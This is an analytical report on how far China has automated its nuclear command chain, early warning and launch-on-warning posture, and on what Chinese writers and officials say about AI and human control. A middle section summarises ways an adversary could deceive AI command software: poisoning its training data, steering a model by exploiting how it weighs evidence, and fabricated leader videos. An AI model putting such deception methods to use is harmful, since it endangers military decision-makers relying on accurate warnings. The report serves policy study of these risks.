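China has been automating this chain for about fifty years. After 1973 its military leaders chose the missile force to develop an automated command system for eventual use across the PLA. Engineers first had to overcome unreliable computers and the difficulty of typing Chinese. During a missile test in October 1985, the force tried a Chinese-character microcomputer that relayed the commander's spoken instructions. By about 1998 every unit had the automated system.

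According to Cunningham, the system transmits commands, merges intelligence and monitors launches as they happen. A distant commander can watch launch preparations by live video and consult maps and weather data. The system also has a "skip-echelon" function, which lets headquarters send an order directly to a brigade, battalion or launch company if an attack has destroyed the base in between. The force has radio, cable, fibre-optic and satellite links, and if all of them fail, an officer can deliver the order in person.

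A Chinese missile-force encyclopedia treats "military command automation system" as another name for a system of command, control, communications and intelligence, and Kania reads the term in much the same way. The term therefore does not imply that a machine makes any decisions. By 2019, China had automated much of the transmission of orders and some of the handling of data in the sequence from sensor to launch.

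Skip-echelon bypasses intermediate headquarters, whereas the command rockets in the Soviet Perimeter system also bypassed the launch crews. Cunningham describes no Chinese equivalent of those rockets, and she found no evidence that China has delegated launch authority to officers in case its leaders die, as the United States did. China has reserve and rear command posts but staffs them only at higher levels of alert. So outsiders don't know how China would retaliate after a surprise attack that killed its leaders. It may have a secret arrangement, or it may accept the risk.

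Submarines make this problem worse because nobody can send an officer with written orders to a submerged boat. Cunningham noted that this could lead China to consider delegating authority to crews. She expected its leaders to face a hard choice between keeping strict control of the submarines and ensuring that they could still retaliate if communications failed.

Much of the hardware has changed since 2019, but there is little public evidence about the command software. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a study of Chinese military writing, offers one small clue. It mentions praise for the director of a Rocket Force research office who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. This suggests that the force now values speed more, but it doesn't show which measures the director removed or whether any of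 them required a person's approval.

### Where China keeps its warheads

For decades, China has guarded against an unauthorised or mistaken launch mainly by storing most of its warheads apart from its missiles. The central depot lies under the Qinling Mountains in Shaanxi province, and warheads move from there to the missile units when the leadership raises the alert level. Cunningham thinks China probably has electronic locks on its weapons too, which would make separate storage redundant as a safeguard. China has kept the practice even though it makes the force easier to destroy in a first strike, and she takes this as a sign that Chinese leaders put strict control ahead of the force's survival.

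The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Dancers at the Knife's Edge*, published in March 2026, traces warheads from the central depot to regional bases and on to the brigades, by road, rail or air. The research was difficult because Chinese sources usually replace the word "warhead" with euphemisms such as "special equipment" or "national treasure", and because China has restricted access to open sources in the past two years. The institute found virtually nothing about how warheads would reach the new silos, where a change in practice would matter most.

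Some evidence suggests that the separation of warheads from missiles is weakening. Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34 warheads, roughly 5 per cent of the stockpile, may have been on missiles in January 2026. This estimate is very uncertain and relies partly on private remarks by American officials that submarines on patrol might carry armed missiles. China has also dug underground facilities at Hami and is digging one at Yumen. These might store warheads close to the silos, where brigade personnel would probably fit them to the missiles. According to a report in The Washington Times (2026), China has a military reason to spread out its warheads because its mountain storage sites are vulnerable to American attack. However, Kristensen and colleagues think that Xi's purges of the Rocket Force make him less likely to hand over warheads in peacetime.

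Software cannot launch a nuclear warhead that is in a depot hundreds of kilometres from its missile. As long as China keeps most of its warheads in storage, a computer error in peacetime could affect only the small number already on missiles. China would have to give up that protection for at least part of its force to be able to launch on warning of a surprise attack.

### The warning sensors

In 2019 China had three large warning radars, in its north-east, south-east and north-west, and no satellites that could detect a missile launch. Cunningham expected a satellite warning system to take about another decade, but by early 2025 China probably had five satellites that could detect a launch, two of them launched in the preceding year or so.

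The satellites carry infrared sensors and sit in geosynchronous orbit, which lets each one watch the same region continuously. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, they can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The radars detect the missile later, when it is thousands of kilometres away and high above the ground. They can corroborate the satellite's alert and supply more data on the attack.

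China also has a much older network for detecting nuclear explosions. The PLA began work on it in 1974 and had ground stations in place by the late 1980s. A PLA glossary lists several ways to detect a blast, including by its seismic waves, radiation and electromagnetic pulse. This network suits a plan to absorb an attack before retaliating, whereas the satellites and larger radars give China the option of responding earlier.

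### Is China moving to launch on warning?

The U.S. Department of Defense judges that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", its translation of a Chinese term for something similar to launch on warning, and will probably keep refining and practising it for the rest of the decade. The Department cites China's satellites and radars, and considers the loaded silos "very likely" intended for this purpose. Such a counterstrike would require launching missiles in quick succession, and the PLA did this with several intercontinental missiles from a training centre in December 2024.

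In an exercise in November 2021, instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to launch from their current position. The Chinese account of the exercise did not specify whether the missiles were nuclear or conventional.

Kristensen and colleagues are not convinced that this is a formal change of posture. In a crisis, China could use the same silos and sensors to disperse its forces and prepare for a rapid launch without committing to fire on warning. The sensors would also be useful for missile defence. They also point out that China has had some missiles in silos since the early 1980s, and that a nuclear attack would more likely follow a period of rising tension than come unexpectedly. Zhang similarly explains the buildup mainly as a response to American missile defences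 and to weapons that threaten China's ability to retaliate.

There is strong evidence that China is increasingly able to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. It has little other reason to rehearse launching silo missiles in quick succession, and missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy can count from space, are poorly placed to survive an attack. There is much weaker evidence that China's leaders have decided to rely on this capability, particularly while they keep most warheads in storage. They may want the option without having decided when to use it.

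China says its nuclear policy has not changed. A November 2025 government white paper repeated the promise not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Chinese military writers reconcile this promise with launching on warning by counting the enemy's launch, not the explosion, as the start of a nuclear war. Kania finds this reasoning in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, which treats a quick counterattack after reliable detection of a nuclear launch as a second strike.

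A sensor that tracks a missile cannot directly observe what kind of warhead it carries, so even a correct detection would not prove that the attack was nuclear. Some Chinese strategists dispute that launching on warning fits the pledge, and others consider it imprudent because a false alarm would leave little room for error. The April 2026 statement does not settle the matter, because it promises a counterstrike if China "suffers a nuclear attack". Most readers would take that to mean after warheads have landed, but a government could stretch the phrase to cover missiles in flight.

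### How much time would Chinese leaders have?

The calculation below shows why launching on warning would increase China's need for fast software. Lowther and McGiffin's figures for attacks on the United States imply that a land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched missile about 15. An American land-based missile aimed at China would cover a comparable distance. The submarine-launched missile's time depends heavily on where the submarine is. The alert time is the slower end of the U.S. Department of Defense estimate. No public source gives Chinese times for the later steps, so those times are assumptions.

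| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | Published figures |
| Satellite detects the launch and the alert reaches a command centre | −4 | −4 | Published estimate |
| Staff confirm the attack | −3 | −3 | Assumption |
| Staff reach the leaders and brief them | −5 | −5 | Assumption |
| Crews receive the order and launch | −5 | −5 | Assumption |
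| **Time left to decide** | **13 minutes** | **−2 minutes** | Illustration |

In this illustration, the leaders would have 13 minutes to respond to a land-based missile. With a submarine-launched missile, they would run out of time before they could begin considering the decision. These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If each of the three assumed steps took half as long, the leaders would have 19.5 minutes for the land-based missile and 4.5 for the submarine-launched one.

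Confirmation may also take longer than three minutes, because a radar on Chinese territory cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. Suppose the missile covers a 10,000-kilometre path at a steady speed in 30 minutes, and the radar first detects it 4,000 kilometres away. Detection would then come 18 minutes after launch, with 12 minutes left. Briefing the leaders and launching would take ten of those, leaving two for the decision. Staff could save time by calling the leaders as soon as the satellite alert came in, but the leaders would still have to wait for the radar before they could be confident that the attack was real.

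If China required two kinds of sensor to agree, as the United States does, it would lose a large part of its warning time. Richter and Tom find that China has the equipment to apply such a rule but probably hasn't adopted one. Chinese researchers are more interested in merging the data from all sensors into a single assessment. Merging is faster and copes better with the failure of one sensor, but it can hide when the assessment relies mostly on one source. Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy prevents them from being highly confident about this.

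Software could speed up the steps around the decision, which would give China's leaders more time to decide and could help keep a human in control. But a submarine-launched missile may leave too little time however fast the software is. China could ride out the attack, as it has long prepared to do with mobile launchers and tunnels. Its leaders could instead approve a response in advance, or let a machine order one. The time pressure alone doesn't determine which they would choose.

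### What the software may decide

China's five satellites and several large radars produce far more data than its three earlier radars did, and the data is useful for a launch on warning only if someone can interpret it within minutes. Chinese industry already sells systems for this. Kania reports that at the 2018 Zhuhai air show, a state electronics company displayed warning systems that merged data from many sources, including one meant to support "strategic counterattacks". China is therefore likely to automate more of its warning and data handling if it hasn't already.

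Observers can learn almost nothing from photographs and tests about how much authority the software has. A radar station looks the same whether its computers display raw tracks to an officer, issue an attack warning or recommend a response. When China launched missiles in quick succession in December 2024, it could have used separate human orders or a single automated sequence. SIPRI describes how far states are bringing AI into nuclear command systems as an area of growing uncertainty.

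It is just as hard to judge whether a weapon can steer itself. In July 2021 China tested a hypersonic glide vehicle that flew around the world, covering about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes. According to the Pentagon, it nearly hit its target. Outsiders could track the vehicle's path, but they could not tell from it whether the route was planned in advance or determined on board during flight.

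Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system, but they base this on what Chinese experts and leaders have written and said, not on anything visible in the hardware. They also list signs that would point to firmer human checks on early warning, such as separate assessments from each type of sensor, combined assessments treated only as advice, or more discussion of false alarms by Chinese leaders. They found few such signs in Chinese journals.

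## What Chinese military and academic writers argue

Chinese officers, weapons engineers and academics publish a good deal about artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons, although the PLA discloses almost nothing about its own command software. Their articles offer some evidence of how much they think a machine should decide. Outsiders mostly know this literature through a few surveys.

### The surveys and their samples

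*Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy. In 2023 the European Leadership Network, a think tank, published an annotated bibliography, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023). China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, published *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* in June 2025. Yuan wrote about the subject again in May 2026, in *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026). For the newest survey, a November 2026 article, Chris Buckley of the *New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former American officials, according to Stanciuc.

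| Survey | Material | Main finding | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saalman, 2018 | 904 writings from universities, military academies and weapons institutes | Authors worry more about missing an attack than about false alarms | A preliminary review; several of the institutes work on conventional equipment |
| Su and Yuan, 2023 | Translated passages from journals and newspapers, plus official documents | Writers disagree about AI's effect on deterrence but broadly agree that humans should make the final decision | No stated rule for choosing the passages |
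| China Brief, 2025 | Journal articles, newspaper commentaries and think-tank papers | Writers see uses for AI in early warning but fear deception and cyberattack | A selection of views, not a count |
| Yuan, 2026 | Chinese and Western publications | Trust in AI remains fairly low, and analysts stress human intervention | No stated sample; much of it repeats the 2023 bibliography |
| *New York Times*, 2026 | More than 100 Chinese studies, plus interviews | Researchers fear that American AI will make China's missiles easier to find and destroy | A journalist's reading, not a count |

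These surveys overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Yuan's 2026 paper repeats several conclusions from the 2023 bibliography almost word for word, including that there is no clear sign that nuclear-armed states intend to apply AI to their nuclear weapons. Readers could easily mistake this for a new finding. Several works also seem to rely on the same commentary, published on 20 July 2021 in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper. China Brief cites it on drone swarms and poisoned data, Richter and Tom on the danger of automated retaliation, and Yuan on AI's effect on nuclear stability.

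### Missing an attack or imagining one

Saalman found that Chinese authors concentrate on preventing false negatives, or failures to detect a real attack, whereas American military analysts give more attention to false alarms. In *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* (Gady 2018), she explained that Chinese planners worry an attack will catch them off guard, perhaps because it uses a technology that China has not matched. This is partly why China tends to answer new American and Russian weapons with similar weapons and countermeasures.

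The fear makes sense for a country with a small arsenal, which might lose most of its missiles in an attack it failed to detect. It also affects how a designer would set up a warning system. Suppose *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *M* is the harm from ignoring a real attack, and *F* is the harm from responding to a false one. Responding does less expected harm than waiting when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

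If the designer considers a missed attack nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should respond once the probability of a real attack passes 10 per cent. If the designer considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and a "response" might mean dispersing launchers rather than firing missiles. But the software has to include some such weighting, and the people who choose it may work far from the leaders who rely on the result.

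Saalman's sample is only indirect evidence of how China would weigh a nuclear alarm. It includes work from an academy for armoured forces, a tactical weapons division and a laboratory for communications networks. Engineers who design a tank sight or a missile seeker naturally worry about missing targets, but their concern is little guide to when Xi Jinping would launch a nuclear missile. Saalman found that most of the research dealt methodically with improving existing equipment.

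Chinese engineers also study false alarms. Richter and Tom found studies from 2019 and 2020 in which researchers linked to the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy examined what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. In 2021 three other Chinese researchers proposed combining several radar scans before declaring a detection. These are technical remedies, not rules about who must check an alarm before it reaches the leadership. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the PLA textbook, stresses rapid response and barely mentions false alarms.

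One exception is Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, who argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers kept their nuclear forces at higher readiness. He was criticising Joe Biden's nuclear policy, but Richter and Tom read his argument as an indirect criticism of China's too.

### What machines could do for commanders

According to China Brief, Chinese experts fear that commanders will receive more warning data than they can absorb in the time available. They argue that AI could screen the data, improve its quality and separate real warnings from false ones, which would leave leaders more time to decide. Richter and Tom attribute this view to several analysts, among them Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, who wrote in the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review* in 2022.

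Han Hongtao, writing in *National Defence Technology* in the same year, proposed using machine learning to compare intelligence from many sources and recognise a nuclear attack in progress. Han argued that it could also help predict when an opponent would produce, deploy or use nuclear weapons, and suggested communication networks that repair themselves after an attack. Self-repairing networks are fairly uncontroversial, but predicting an opponent's use of nuclear weapons is close to what the KGB attempted with its computer model in the 1980s, and has the same weakness.

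Some scholars also expect AI to generate options for commanders. China Brief attributes this idea to a 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence*, which covers responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. PLA writers can study an American model, Deep Green. Su and Yuan translate a description of this military research programme, which aimed to automate much of staff officers' forecasting and calculation. The software would draw up several plans, and the commander would choose among them without studying every detail. Deep Green was not a nuclear system, but in a nuclear version, software would determine which options the leader saw.

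A few writers think that better information would make a crisis less dangerous. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a 2018 report in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust each other and have to guess at intentions. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help states check compliance with arms control agreements. Kania thought that new technology might be stabilising if it gave China more confidence in its command system, but warned that complex, untested systems could increase the risk of miscalculation.

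### Poisoned data, deepfakes and cyberattack

Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, argued the opposing case in April 2025 in *The Paper*, a Shanghai news outlet. According to China Brief, his main argument is that bringing AI into nuclear command systems will raise the risk of escalation in several ways. The more AI a state builds into these systems, he argues, the more exposed it becomes to miscalculation and technical weaknesses.

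Scarce training data is one such weakness. According to a passage in Su and Yuan's bibliography, command software has few examples to learn from, these often lack labels showing the correct judgement, and nobody has tested the models on real combat data. Another writer suggests filling the gap with online war games and civilian resources. Games could supply many examples, but the software would learn how people behave under a designer's rules and might still be badly wrong about a real nuclear crisis.

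An enemy could also deceive the software. Chinese writers describe several methods:

- It could contaminate the data on which engineers train a recognition program.
- It could hide its mobile missile launchers or change their appearance.
- It could work out how a model weighs information, then reveal some facts and conceal others to steer the model to a wrong conclusion.
- It could pass fabricated video or audio of senior leaders to another country's intelligence service.

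In 2021 analysts from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that AI could help a cyberattacker paralyse nuclear weapons systems very quickly. The victim would have little time to detect the attack or identify the attacker, and might feel pressure to use its weapons while they still worked. They thought this pressure would be worse for a state that launches on warning. But AI can also search a country's own systems for flaws, and some writers expect a long contest in which each side keeps finding weaknesses and repairing them.

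Chinese writers disagree most directly about false alarms. Optimists expect AI to filter them out, but Su and Yuan write in one passage that people will find it hard to intervene in an "intelligent" warning system and stop a false alarm. Both could be right. Suppose a system produces ten false alarms a year and operators wrongly accept one in a hundred, or about one every ten years. If better software cuts the number to one a year, but operators come to trust it and accept one false alarm in five, they will accept about one every five years.

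Yuan concludes that Chinese analysts still have relatively little trust in AI, partly because nobody can fully explain its errors. An officer who distrusts AI is less likely to act on a false warning, but could also dismiss a correct one. The Chinese writers Saalman discusses fear a dismissed warning most.

### Automated launch

Chinese writers disagree much less about who should decide on nuclear use. Su and Yuan find a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that humans should make the final decision and that AI should only assist in strategic command, however capable it becomes. Richter and Tom cite a *PLA Daily* writer who used nuclear false alarms in 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Another Chinese writer in Su and Yuan's bibliography wants nuclear-armed states to ban AI from nuclear command and control altogether.

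A 2020 article by Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin in the *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* comes closest to a contrary view. They list three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: better intelligence analysis and decision support, better command systems, and launchers with more autonomy. They consider such launchers technically achievable, but name reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's willingness to trust such a system as obstacles.

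This falls short of proposing an automatic launch order. A more autonomous launcher might drive itself to a firing position and prepare its missile, but still wait for a human command to fire. However, two of the three obstacles, reliability and trust, could shrink as the technology improves. A writer whose only stated objection to automated launch is that the software is unreliable would have no stated reason to oppose it if the software became reliable.

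In 2018 Saalman told Gady that the technical and strategic journals she surveyed contained relatively little discussion of keeping a human in the loop. Su and Yuan reported the consensus five years later. Chinese opinion may have become more cautious, but the difference could also come from the samples. Su and Yuan drew on many political scientists, who are more likely than radar engineers to discuss who should hold authority.

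### Can American AI find China's missiles and submarines?

The dispute most relevant to China's posture is over whether its forces would survive. According to the studies in the *Times* review, AI could help the United States detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for its missiles to survive.

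The pessimists worry particularly about attacks with conventional weapons. AI could combine satellite images and other intelligence to locate mobile launchers, then guide precise non-nuclear missiles or drone swarms to them. The 2021 *PLA Daily* commentary warned that this could produce "unilaterally assured destruction", in which one side can disarm the other without facing retaliation. A March 2025 study from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies predicted that China would respond by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

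Other Chinese writers think the danger is exaggerated. A 2020 article in the *Journal of International Studies* pointed out that drones with conventional explosives are poor weapons against reinforced silos and have less range than ballistic missiles. Geography also protects launchers hidden in mountain caves and submarines in a large ocean. Su and Yuan argue in several passages that AI will mainly change conventional war, and that enough nuclear weapons will survive a first strike for the attacked country to retaliate. One writer concludes that the major powers will not change their nuclear strategies because of AI.

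The disagreement over whether uncrewed underwater vehicles threaten submarines depends largely on where the search takes place. If one vehicle could detect a submarine up to 10 kilometres away, it would cover about 314 square kilometres. Watching a patrol area of one million square kilometres would take about 3,200 vehicles, even with no overlap, while five could watch a strait 100 kilometres wide. The detection range is an assumption, and a quiet submarine might pass much closer without being detected. But the difference in numbers explains why some Chinese analysts expect cheap vehicles to threaten submarines at choke points, while sceptics doubt that anyone could deploy enough of them to search the open ocean.

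China has reason to take the threat seriously, because its missile submarines must pass through fairly narrow waters to reach the open Pacific. An expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing noted in 2024 that China also has fewer missile submarines than the leading nuclear powers, and that its submarines perform worse.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing forecast that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make a decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds at most. They were not describing an existing system or a goal for China. Their figure is unrelated to the 90 seconds in which China's satellites reportedly detect a missile launch.

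The ninety-second forecast is hard to accept if it covers everything from the first warning to the launch order, because sensors need time to track a missile and staff need time to reach the president. It is more plausible for analysing the data and choosing from prepared options, or for approving a strike that the United States had already planned. The forecast is better evidence of what Chinese military researchers fear than of what American software can do. If their colleagues share that fear, the writers who believe China's forces will survive anyway may have trouble persuading them that China can safely wait.

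### Missiles and underwater vehicles that steer themselves

Chinese engineers write more freely about weapons that guide themselves than about letting machines order a launch. In 2018 Zhao Yinghai, who directed an AI research office at a state missile manufacturer, told *China Youth Daily* that AI in a missile's radar could help it recognise targets and resist jamming. He also expected AI to help missiles make decisions independently and coordinate with one another. In 2020 two PLA analysts, Wen Lihao and Long Kun, suggested that AI could make nuclear delivery systems more accurate, more autonomous and harder to deceive. Stanciuc reports that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences.

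Saalman's 2026 survey lists Chinese weapons that may already use AI, based on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. She lists hypersonic glide vehicles and the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, under precision guidance and manoeuvring. She lists drones, uncrewed underwater vehicles and the CJ-10 cruise missile, which she describes as dual-capable, under autonomy and swarming.

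Saalman's list is useful, but it does not separate weapons that correct their own course from any that choose their own targets. Many of the systems are not nuclear weapons, and the list's inclusion of underwater vehicles is not evidence that China has built an equivalent of Russia's Poseidon. In 2018 Saalman told Gady that there was no sign of AI going directly into a Chinese nuclear weapon. Her newer list suggests that AI could now be entering the guidance of such weapons, but it does not show that any nuclear missile chooses its own target.

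Even conventional underwater vehicles could affect nuclear decisions. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017), Tong Zhao and Li Bin give the example of an American vehicle hunting Chinese attack submarines. China might suspect that the vehicle was really looking for missile submarines and conclude that its nuclear deterrent was in danger. The writer in Su and Yuan who wants to ban AI from nuclear command also opposes putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed, AI-enabled vehicles, fearing that humans would lose control of them.

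### How much weight this writing can bear

It is hard to tell which of these writers know how China would launch its weapons. The researchers at the Academy of Military Science are probably closest to policy because the academy helps develop PLA doctrine and answers to the Central Military Commission. Zhang Gaosheng's institute connects him to diplomats, who do not run the missile force. Researchers linked to the Early Warning Academy or to a missile test complex presumably understand the sensors but may know nothing about launch procedures. Zhao and Li, who drew on anonymous interviews, write that compartmentalisation in the Chinese system has slowed the study of accidental escalation. A university scholar who writes that humans will always control nuclear weapons may just be repeating official statements.

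Much of the literature is about the United States. Su and Yuan found that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command remained focused on China's competitors, and Yuan wrote in 2026 that public information about how China itself was integrating AI was still hard to find. Some Chinese writers describe American projects as threats, while others recommend learning from them. Some of the ideas also began in the West. Wen and Long's list of nuclear uses for AI follows a 2019 English-language article by James Johnson. A Western survey that presents such a list as Chinese thinking is partly repeating Western ideas.

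The absence of articles about China's own systems in Chinese journals is weak evidence that the systems do not exist, because censors may keep the subject out of print however much or little the PLA has automated. The *PLA Daily* commentary is somewhat more informative, since the military's newspaper is unlikely to have attacked a policy that its leaders had openly approved. But it dates from 2021, and its author may not have known about a secret programme.

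Kulacki (2024) argues in *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* that satellite images are good evidence that China is building silos, but that inferring its reasons from the wording of Chinese publications depends far more on the analyst's judgement. China Brief concedes that its own survey has "limited predictive power".

Chinese positions have also changed before. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) notes that the PLA has moved towards launch under attack, a posture China used to criticise the United States and Russia for adopting. Chinese arguments against automated retaliation are therefore better evidence of current opinion than of what the PLA will build in ten years.

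## What China's government has said and agreed to

China's government has said much less about machines in nuclear command than Chinese military writers have, but its statements carry more authority. The most specific is one sentence from November 2024, in which Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since then, Chinese officials have mostly spoken about AI in general.

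### From Geneva to Lima

China and the United States agreed to hold official talks on AI after Xi and Biden met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and covered AI's risks and global governance, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. The talks produced no joint commitment. Earlier that month Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. In July China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so a joint nuclear statement looked unlikely.

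Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They added that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts with laying the groundwork. Brookings, an American think tank, ran those talks with Tsinghua University, so it has an interest in saying this. But the explanation is plausible because the experts had been working on the subject since 2019.

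Both governments published the Lima sentence, and CCTV repeated it in October 2026, almost two years later and under a different American president. Beijing apparently still regards it as part of the record. However, it is a political statement, not a treaty, and it defines no terms and provides for no inspections or penalties.

The Chinese version, 维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, is also slightly ambiguous. Its natural reading matches the English, but it could also mean upholding a decision that humans control the *use* of nuclear weapons, which would include sending the order and the launch itself. The narrower reading is safer because it is the only one that fits both languages.

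### Military AI summits and the United Nations

Since 2023 a group of governments has held international summits on responsible military AI. China endorsed the general call to action at the first, in The Hague. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, took place two months before Lima and produced a broader text. This "blueprint for action" asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, which was essentially the Western pledge of 2022. About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the final declaration.

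China gave no detailed public reason for rejecting the Seoul text, which covered much more than nuclear weapons, so one can't conclude that it refused specifically because it wanted to automate its warning systems. Still, China rejected wording that covered the information behind a nuclear decision, and about ten weeks later accepted wording that covered only the decision.

At the United Nations, China has mainly discussed autonomous weapons in general. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to act in ways that go beyond what humans expected.

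A ban on weapons that meet all five conditions would be narrow. A system like Perimeter would fail at least two of them, because people could switch it off after activating it and it follows rules that do not evolve. China's proposal would therefore allow an automated retaliation system with an off switch. China was not writing about nuclear command, so this gap in the definition is not evidence that it plans to build such a system.

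Chinese diplomats have since connected AI more directly with nuclear risk. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risk of miscalculation, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He added that weapons should remain under human control. The foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles nuclear weapons, is now also responsible for AI, according to the same report.

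China's latest arms control white paper, from November 2025, treats military AI as a subject for international rules, alongside outer space and cyberspace. China's main nuclear commitment is still no first use, which restricts when it may use nuclear weapons but not how much of the work before a launch it may automate.

### The Beijing and Washington summits

Xi and Donald Trump met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold government talks on AI. China's foreign ministry said in July that it was willing to work with the United States to carry out that understanding (*外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识*, 2026).

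The details came out of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams had discussed AI during economic consultations in September. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then announced that he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents. On 24 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm this. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to earlier announcements and to the responsible department, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？*

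China confirmed the agreement two days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. So an American announcement may be true even if a Chinese official refuses to confirm it.

During the visit, Xi spoke of the duty to keep the development of AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that China's summary of the talks proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Both statements cover AI in general, including civilian products, and neither specifies which decisions in a nuclear command system a human must make.

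In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews repost of a Straits Times story. Testing commercial models has little to do with China's early-warning software. The incident channel is more relevant because, if one country's software got into the other's military network by mistake, a prompt explanation might stop the victim from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack.

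Kevin Rudd, who leads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already operating. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but that need not mean holding a session. China's official accounts of the meeting mention no session. On 23 November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an online event, covered how the two countries were moving forward with both the dialogue and the channel. Officials may have met privately, as they did during the trade talks, but there is no public result.

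### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent made the broadest claim so far about what China has accepted. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

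The Chinese account is narrower. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for better communication to guard against AI safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Nothing in it refers to military decisions or nuclear weapons. The longer Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), has a sentence on AI with the same content. Both versions present the sentence as Xi's statement, not as something the two presidents agreed.

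The Chinese-language version lists "super intelligence" (超级智能) among the areas in which Trump wanted more cooperation, a detail the English version lacks. In Xi's remarks, it uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence (人工智能). The White House had announced in September that both sides would adopt "super intelligence" as the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If China did agree to that, its state media were not applying the agreement to Xi's words two months later. This is another case in which the American account of an agreement went further than Chinese practice, though the name itself is unimportant.

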